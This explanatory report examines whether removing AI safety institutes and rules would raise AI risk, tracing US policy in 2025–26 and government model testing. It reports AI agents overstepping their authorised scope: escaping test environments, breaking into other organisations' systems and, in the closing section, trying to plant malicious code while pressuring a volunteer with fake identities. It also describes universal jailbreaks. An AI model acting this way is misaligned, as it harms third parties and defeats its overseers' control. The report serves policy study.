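# Would removing AI safety institutes and regulation increase the threat from advanced AI?

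## The institutions, the rules, and what removing them could mean

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and research their risks, usually without any power to block a release. The British government founded the first in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or a similar body. Over the same period, some legislatures passed laws that bind frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters see the institutes and the laws as a defence against catastrophe. Critics say that they achieve little, or that they add to the danger by slowing the more careful developers or by giving governments control of a powerful technology.

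This report considers three threats. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. In a seizure of power, a small group, such as a company's leaders, a government or an army, uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named all three, describing the last as the danger that AI might "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few".

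Loss of control looked the most speculative of these in 2023, but it looks less so now. In July 2026 the British institute and two frontier companies published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. These events were far from catastrophic, but they were the same kind of failure on a small scale.

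Of the threats from advanced AI, seizure of power is the one the institutes are least suited to addressing. The British government said its institute would test for abilities useful to attackers, harms to society, weak safeguards and loss of control. Testers can find out whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but not what a president or a chief executive will do with the model.

### What an AI safety institute does

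Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, described the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. All three did research, helped to write standards and linked governments with companies and academics, and testing was part of all this work.

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a company gives the institute access to a model before release. Staff test for dangerous abilities, for instance by asking the model for expert-level help with biology or chemistry, or by having it attack computer systems. They also try to get past its safeguards with prompts, known as jailbreaking, and have it carry out long, multi-step tasks on its own to judge whether people could still control it. The institute reports its findings to the company and to its own government,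 and the company decides what to do. The British government said from the start that its institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions.

A regulator, by contrast, can demand documents, order changes and fine a company that refuses. The European Union's AI Office has these powers over general-purpose models and also runs evaluations. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found an evaluation body in eleven of them, but only the EU's could act on its findings.

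The institutes' lack of hard powers was partly deliberate. Araujo and colleagues argued that it spared them much bureaucracy and political conflict, and so let them keep up with a fast-moving field. In Germany, interest groups have argued that keeping the institute separate from regulators would let developers cooperate on trust, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. But without hard powers, the institutes depend on voluntary cooperation. Companies can stop cooperating with the British institute whenever they like, and it has no recourse, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats as a form of domination. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also attributes the institutes' influence to political backing and the goodwill of industry.

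### How the institutes began, and where they exist

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Their resources were unequal from the beginning. Araujo and colleagues put the British budget at about £100 million, with dozens of researchers, and the American one at $10 million, with around a dozen staff.

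Governments agreed in 2024 to link the institutes in a network. Its members in mid-2026 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members are not exactly the countries that have institutes. The eleven bodies that Schwab and colleagues counted include German, Indian and Swiss ones but none in Kenya. Germany's is the newest. Its National Security Council decided to set it up on 8 June 2026, and it is starting as a virtual body that borrows staff and skills from the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator. New York State also launched a research centre in November 2026 with a remit to test frontier systems independently, as Daws (2026) reported in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY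 Binghamton*.

In 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the network dropped the word "safety" from their names, while others, such as Canada's and Singapore's, kept it. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February. The American one, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The American institute changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

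Mandates have also changed. On its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST commits the institute to voluntary agreements with developers and to unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples. The institute must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the duties of such a body can include opposing other countries' rules.

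### Kinds of rule

Laws on frontier AI require very different things of companies, so an estimate of the harm from repealing them has to start with which kind of law is being repealed.

A disclosure rule makes a company publish, or hand to an authority, an account of how it assesses and limits danger. The rule forbids nothing, so any effect comes through people who read the account and can act on it, such as customers, journalists, employees and judges. An incident-reporting rule requires a company to notify an authority when something serious has gone wrong, for example when an agent has broken out of its test environment. The report comes too late to prevent that incident but may help prevent the next one.

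Testing requirements apply before harm occurs. EU law requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. They also found that most of the texts calling for safety tests don't define a passing result. Without that definition, a testing duty works much like a disclosure rule, because the company records what it learns and may release the model anyway.

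Under licensing, a company needs permission before it trains or releases a model. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a similar "stop authority" over training runs above a stated amount of computing power, releases above a stated level of capability, and agents allowed to operate outside a sealed test environment. The person holding this authority would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. Pacing limits the speed of development, for example through a ceiling on computing power or a compulsory wait before the next, more capable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

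Little existing law outside the United States and China resembles licensing or pacing. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are binding; the rest are guidance, strategies and drafts. Of the 127 prohibitions among them, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, and none takes effect at a set level of capability. This matters because an authority can test for a capability before release but can enforce a ban on a use only after someone breaks it. Most of these countries therefore have few binding duties on developers that a government could repeal.

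### What "removal" covers

People who talk of removing AI oversight may have any of four acts in mind.

If a government abolished its AI safety institute, the staff would disperse and their testing would be hard for outsiders to replace. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations touching on national security, since these need very sensitive knowledge. Some of the work would survive, because UK AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, and other institutes and private evaluators already use it.

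A government can also make an institute ineffective without closing it, by cutting off its access to models or its freedom to publish. Another country's government can do the same. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, but the institute had no legal way to restore it because it cannot compel a company to share anything.

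Repealing a disclosure law is different again, because outsiders lose their right to the information even though testing may continue unchanged and some companies may still publish by choice.

Lastly, a legislature can decline to pass binding limits. In this common case nothing is removed, and any loss or gain exists only by comparison with a law that never took effect. Britain had passed no frontier AI bill by early 2026. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya had drafted bills with binding evaluation duties but had enacted none by the end of July.

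The four acts can affect one another. Araujo and colleagues thought companies probably gave institutes access to models partly because they feared stronger enforcement if they refused. If that is right, a government that credibly rules out legislation weakens its institute even if it leaves the institute itself unchanged.

The effect of removing safety institutes and regulation also depends on what replaces them, and one possible replacement is self-regulation by companies. Trump gathered the heads of the leading firms in September 2026 to sign a voluntary framework for this, as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Companies have little internal oversight to support it, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and only OpenAI and the South Korean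 firm Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety.

Another candidate is executive discretion, where a president or minister decides case by case, without a statute setting out how. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 may work this way. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members, under the director of national intelligence. Military control would go further and put the testing or the systems themselves under the armed forces, largely in secret. Military and civilian oversight already overlap in the United States. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records that the testing taskforce set up by the Commerce Department's institute in November 2024 included the Defense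 Department and the National Security Agency from the start. Courts can also make companies pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying may change what companies do beforehand.

### The comparison as arithmetic

Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10%, and the developers covered by a rule account for 80% of that risk. If the rule has a 30% chance of changing their conduct, and the change would halve the risk they cause, then the rule reduces the total risk by 1.2 percentage points on average (10% × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5).

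The rule's side effects could reduce or reverse this benefit. If the rule also adds 0.5 points of risk in some other way, it still lowers risk by 0.7 points overall, but if it adds 1.5 points, it raises overall risk by 0.3 points. Modest changes to the other inputs can also turn the benefit into a net increase in risk.

| Invented case | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) | Net change in risk (points) |
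|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as above, small side effect | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Figures as above, large side effect | 1.2 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Chance of changed conduct is 10%, not 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Covered developers cause 40% of the risk, not 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The 30% has to count only change that would not have happened without the law. If a voluntary pact alone would have given a 20% chance of the same conduct, the law accounts for only ten of the thirty percentage points and removes 0.4 points of risk. Repeal also does not simply reverse the effects of adoption. Suppose the rule did change conduct and therefore cut the risk by the full four points, but half of that reduction outlasts repeal because companies have built the teams and formed the habits. Repeal then brings back two points of risk, minus whatever risk the rule's side effects had been adding.

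This is why people who agree about the danger of advanced AI can disagree about whether removing institutes and rules would raise or lower it. They may disagree about whether a law would change what companies build or only their paperwork. Some think nearly all the risk comes from firms the law can reach, while others worry about developers abroad or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. They may also disagree about side effects, including any from testing itself. Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, asked whether UK AISI was reducing AI's risks or creating new ones.

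A higher estimate of the baseline risk also doesn't settle whether the rule reduces risk overall, because its side effects may grow with the danger. If the baseline risk is 20% instead of 10%, the rule removes 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.2. But if careless development is also twice as deadly, and the rule lets a careless developer take the lead, it adds 3.0 points instead of 1.5 and still does net harm.

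The make-up of the 10% can matter as much as its size. A hypothetical licensing law could cut the risks of misuse and loss of control by 12% but raise the risk of a seizure of power by 15%, because officials gain a say over who may build the strongest systems. For someone who assigns seven of the ten points to misuse and loss of control and three to seizure of power, the law lowers total risk by about 0.4 points, but with those weights reversed it raises total risk by about 0.7 points.

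## What happened when the United States withdrew federal oversight, 2025 to 2026

The United States is the closest thing to a test of removal, because it withdrew much of its federal oversight of frontier AI in 2025 and rebuilt part of it in 2026. President Trump cancelled the executive order that required companies to report to the government, and his administration changed the name and mission of the Commerce Department's AI safety institute, but the institute stayed open and kept testing models.

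### The withdrawal in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which had been in force for less than fifteen months. The order required companies to notify the government before training a model using far more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4, and then to file reports, as the AI Safety Newsletter explained at the time. The threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, as De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Developers also had to run safety tests and give the government the results before release, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

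The new administration called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order telling officials to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration reasoned that the country was in a race, mainly with China, and that companies were more likely to win it if the government did not interfere. In December 2025 Trump signed an order targeting the states' differing AI laws, which he regarded as a costly burden on developers.

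The institute became CAISI in June 2025. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* describes the new mission as standards and industry coordination "rather than safety evaluation". That slightly overstates the change, because under the Action Plan, the institute was to evaluate Chinese frontier models for signs of Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results where appropriate. The new policy therefore kept some government testing, at least of foreign models.

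The institute also lost little money, because its budget was already small. In 2026 it was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press (AP). OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since the Biden years and still had relationships with it in 2026, so the change of administration did not clearly interrupt testing.

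### Mythos, and new testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. The company withheld it from general release and gave access to selected organisations so that they could look for flaws in their systems before attackers did. Governments and banks were still alarmed, because criminals could use such a model to find the same flaws.

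The institute also lost its new director that month, when the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, four days after he started. In August, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary that many people attributed the dismissal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

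The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. The AP reports that he resigned. In his letter, Khanna also describes the departure as a resignation in one passage, but in another he cites public reporting that the White House had ousted both men. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director, and the institute still had no permanent director in early November.

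Meanwhile the institute's testing programme was growing. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give the institute new models before release, to be checked for cyberattack vulnerabilities, potential for military misuse and other national-security flaws. The department later deleted the announcement without explanation. The Next Web cautioned that the deletion did not necessarily mean the end of the programme. Several federal officials had questioned whether the government should hold unreleased models, because foreign spies might try to steal them.

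### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump was due to sign a new AI order on 21 May but pulled out because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a revised version twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. The main change cut the time allowed for reviewing a model before release from 90 days to 30. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some people in the industry had asked for 14. The revision also gave the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, a consulting role that was not in the draft.

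The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the review in stages. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model in progress qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the government and developer choose together which partners get early access. Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends at the release to partners, which can come well before the public release, although most press accounts describe it as 30 days before public release.

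All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using the section to create any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. PPC Land nevertheless called it "a full circle", fairly, because both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public did. But the two orders would cover different models. Biden's threshold was a quantity of computing power, which a company can calculate before training starts, while the 2026 threshold is a secret score for hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone build a biological weapon or resisted its operators' control. The institute can still examine biological risks under its own agreements, but the order does not require anyone to.

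Analysts whom PPC Land interviewed or quoted disagreed about what a voluntary review could achieve. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, expected the leading American companies to take part, if only to prevent tougher rules. Craig McDonogh, who runs an advisory firm, saw a selection problem, because companies that already test carefully will submit their models and gain a kind of endorsement, while less careful ones can decline without penalty and Chinese developers will not submit anything. Ferren's colleague Vinh Nguyen thought the hardest task was deciding what to cover, because a model that looks unremarkable on its own can become a powerful cyber tool inside an automated system with access to real infrastructure.

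Ferren was largely right about the big American companies. OpenAI worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google provided a cyber model ahead of its release the same month, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. But their cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary. In June the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for nineteen days. De Mooy writes that in the weeks after the order the process had no published criteria or defined timelines. The review had no legal force of its own, but officials applied pressure, and companies knew that the government had other powers and would use them. They probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

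### The halt to public reports

About a week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. The institute would continue testing and sharing its findings inside the government, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some people in the administration objected that the order gave a new group work the institute already did. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute only days before.

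Members of both parties complained. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let the institute publish again "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in the review but argued that outsiders needed the institute's findings too (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). For example, he said, businesses could use the institute's published research on serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to avoid unsafe products.

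Khanna said in August that the institute had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had directed it to study both. He gave the commerce secretary until 1 September to explain this, the removal of the two directors and the deletion of the documents on testing agreements.

His letter also contains evidence that the halt was not total. In July, after the order to stop, NIST's website carried the American and British institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their tests. But because the assessment covered a foreign model, it does not help an American buyer who wants to know what the government has found in an American one.

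### A framework that stayed secret

The June order gave agencies until about 1 August to design the framework for the voluntary reviews. On 4 August officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, and the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finalised the framework that month but had still not published it as of 10 September. On 9 September a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

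There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A published hacking benchmark could show attackers which skills the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but she objects that the government has long been able to publish its rules without revealing its methods. Export controls on encryption and computer hardware, for instance, have used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept how they assessed products classified. A developer could therefore work out its obligations without learning how the tests worked.

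She argues that under the AI framework, a developer can't tell in advance whether a model will be covered, when the 30 days will begin, what happens when they run out or what route of appeal is available. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants any government restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

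### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in several cases breaking into other organisations' systems. In response, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures.

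The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
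2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

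On paper the Accord is broader than the June order, because it covers biological and chemical risks and the behaviour of the models themselves, while the order's benchmark covers only hacking. The fourth layer would also be new for most of the companies that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could satisfy all four layers with weak controls. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were carrying out the agreement.

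| | Biden order (2023–2025) | June 2026 order | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Frontier models of the six signatories |
| What developers do | Give notice before training and share test results | Give the government access for up to 30 days | Run controls and audits |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
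| Who receives the findings | Federal government | Federal agencies | The company's own board |

The AP reported on 8 November that a White House office had recently asked the institute's staff to report to it informally, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or tone down findings that were awkward for the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. Both could turn out to be true. With publication halted, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had softened a finding.

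### How much the episode can show

None of this shows directly whether the withdrawal made a catastrophe more likely. No catastrophe occurred under the Biden order or in the two years after it, but that is very weak evidence. If the withdrawal had doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe would have fallen only from about 98% to about 96%.

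Smaller incidents are more common, but they can't show whether the withdrawal increased the threat either. The escapes from test environments in 2026 came after the withdrawal, but models had also become much more capable by then, and agents able to break into another company's systems would have been a new danger under any president. UK AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in its own tests, even though the UK had kept its institute. There is no earlier count to compare with, because what the public knows about the American cases comes mostly from the companies' own disclosures. Sending notices and test reports to Washington probably wouldn't have made a company's test environment more secure unless officials had read them closely and pressed for changes.

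State laws and the EU's AI Act still applied to the companies, so the episode shows at most the effect of removing one layer of oversight. If those laws kept companies careful, the American experience understates the effect of removing all oversight. Their protection had limits, though. People CNBC interviewed said the European Commission had to seek Washington's permission before Anthropic would share Mythos with it.

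No country offers a good comparison with the United States. Britain kept its institute, but the institute mostly tests the same American models, so its work doesn't show what those companies would have done under steadier oversight at home. The three leading American developers can't be compared with one another either, because federal policy changed for all of them at the same time.

We can learn more from the episode about how governments behave. Within seventeen months, an administration that had promised to keep out of AI development was reviewing models before release, which suggests that governments that withdraw oversight tend to restore it once a model frightens officials. Mythos is the most likely cause, because it appeared two months before the order and the order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity. Klare also points to the dispute with Anthropic over military use, which had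 made officials more eager to control their suppliers. That may explain some of the pressure on Anthropic, but it does not explain a benchmark for hacking ability that applies to every developer.

If withdrawal does reverse itself, it does less long-run harm than it first appears to, but the reversal came late. Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, and the framework was not final until August. Between those months, the main safeguard was Anthropic's own decision to restrict access, and a less cautious company might have released a similar model to everyone. If the Biden order had survived, the government might have been notified of the training run, provided that the run crossed the threshold. That would have helped only modestly, because notice of a run does not reveal what the model will be able to do, and the institute already had a relationship with Anthropic.

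The clearest losses were in public knowledge and the institute's independence. Testing continued and spread to more companies, but buyers, researchers and most of Congress could no longer see the results. Officials removed a director, deleted a web page, stopped publication and changed whom the staff answered to. They did this by instruction, without a vote in any legislature. A statute that set the institute's reporting line and required it to publish would have made most of those steps harder, but it would not have guaranteed better testing, which also depends on money and companies' cooperation.

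## What government testing of AI models finds and changes

Testing a model lowers the threat only if somebody acts on the results, and even then an institute deserves credit only for weaknesses that the developer's own staff and private testers would have missed. Developers and institutes have described several evaluations in enough detail to judge this, though most accounts come from participants, who have an interest in presenting the work as useful.

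### From access to release

Testers need more access to a model than customers have, because customers see only the answers that get through the developer's filters. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, to test protections against biological misuse, UK AISI received prototypes of the filters, OpenAI's internal policy on such misuse, and versions of the models without some of the usual guardrails. The institute's staff could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check users' conversations, and run tests with some of the protections switched off.

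Testers then choose threat scenarios, which set out who might attack what and where a model could help. OpenAI's scenarios for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each one, staff ask whether the model reduces the expertise, time or money an attacker needs, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

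Testers usually turn the filters off when they measure dangerous abilities, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. UK AISI tests hacking on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to work through many steps to reach protected data. Scores depend on how much computing power the testers allow. Research listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* found that raising the limit changed both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve. A low score can therefore come from a low limit on computing power.

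Testers check a model's safeguards by turning them back on and trying to get past them. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many forbidden requests.

The testers report each problem in enough detail for the developer's engineers to reproduce it. The developer may retrain the model or its monitors, adjust the product's settings, or change how it enforces its rules on users. The testers can then attack the new version. But the developer may also release the model without fixing the weakness.

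### The ChatGPT agent tests of 2025

In July 2025 a team from CAISI, the American institute, worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT agent, a product that uses a computer and visits websites for a user. The team had early access and later tested the released product. It found two security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's staff first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

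The company called the flaws "novel", so its own staff had presumably not found them. But the team seems to have found them after the release. If so, the work protected users but didn't inform the decision to launch.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff met OpenAI's about once a week and attacked successive versions of the protections. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies and further training of the filters. OpenAI and its other partners had put more than 5,000 hours into testing the same kind of safeguard, which suggests that the institute found weaknesses others had overlooked.

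It also had help that no criminal would have. For example, OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some weaknesses would have been much harder to find without such access. By the end, UK AISI judged the protections substantially stronger. Universal attacks now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded. In a short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI credited the in-depth access that developers gave it, but neither account gives a before-and-after figure for the difficulty of an attack.

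FAR.AI, a private group, also tested ChatGPT agent. VentureBeat reported that the group found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and criticised the product for relying so heavily on monitoring that one failure there could undo the other safeguards. That criticism was useful, and FAR.AI had far less testing time than UK AISI. The results show that more testers with more time find more weaknesses, not that government testers are better at the work.

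### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, four private teams and UK AISI all tested GPT-5.6 for universal jailbreaks, which allows a closer comparison.

OpenAI's own automated search for attacks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 80 years' work for a single chip. With the safeguards off, its best attack let the model complete 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, almost the same as the model's normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and after further fixes it stopped working. The private teams had access from 3 June and worked for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before it launched the model.

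UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of an OpenAI model, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and did not appear to reduce the model's skill. Before the model launched, OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

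This is the strongest public evidence that a state tester can add something. A reader who knew only about the company's automated search might have concluded that attackers had no way through, when only one attack had stopped working. However, OpenAI does not say whether the private teams found the same jailbreaks, and UK AISI was fast partly because of its access, which included the exact wording of the company's policies. The institute's findings led to fixes for particular vulnerabilities but did not prevent the release, and both sides expected the system to have other vulnerabilities.

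Safeguards seem to be getting harder to defeat. In its report on trends at the frontier, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that the better-protected one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of government testing, because developers were also improving their training methods over the same period.

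The American government affected the timing of GPT-5.6's public release. OpenAI previewed the models' abilities for officials and, at their request, first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners. This gave the company more time for testing before the public got access. The limited release came from officials' influence over the company, though, and OpenAI does not attribute the request to any particular test result.

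OpenAI and private testers measured Astra's dangerous abilities without needing a government to point them out. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety framework. Irregular, a private security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Four private teams looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's account of this testing lists no government tester, so there is no way to tell whether UK AISI would have got past the model's safeguards again.

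OpenAI and UK AISI reached different results on Astra's behaviour. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 at staying within its authorised scope and drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results could be right, because a model may behave better in everyday coding and worse in a hard hacking exercise. But customers who had only OpenAI's report would have had a more favourable view of Astra's behaviour.

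Outsiders can learn much less about the American institute's tests of American models because officials halted its public reports in June. All the model evaluations NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese systems: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The institute has also published practices for responding to incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from AI.

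### When agents acted outside the test

UK AISI discovered by accident that AI agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In late July 2026, its staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all, with internet access and with the developers' hacking filters turned off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions, all from ten of these runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

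The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff noticed it on the 28th, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The evaluation had no dedicated monitoring of the agents. The institute admits that it had accepted open internet access for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

It is harder to judge how much the incident shows about the models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, but agents also went outside that scope when they had what they needed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as off limits. UK AISI could not tell when the main agent understood that its targets were real.

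The institute has since tightened its control of internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It is also working with both developers on the causes and has asked METR, a private evaluator, to review what happened.

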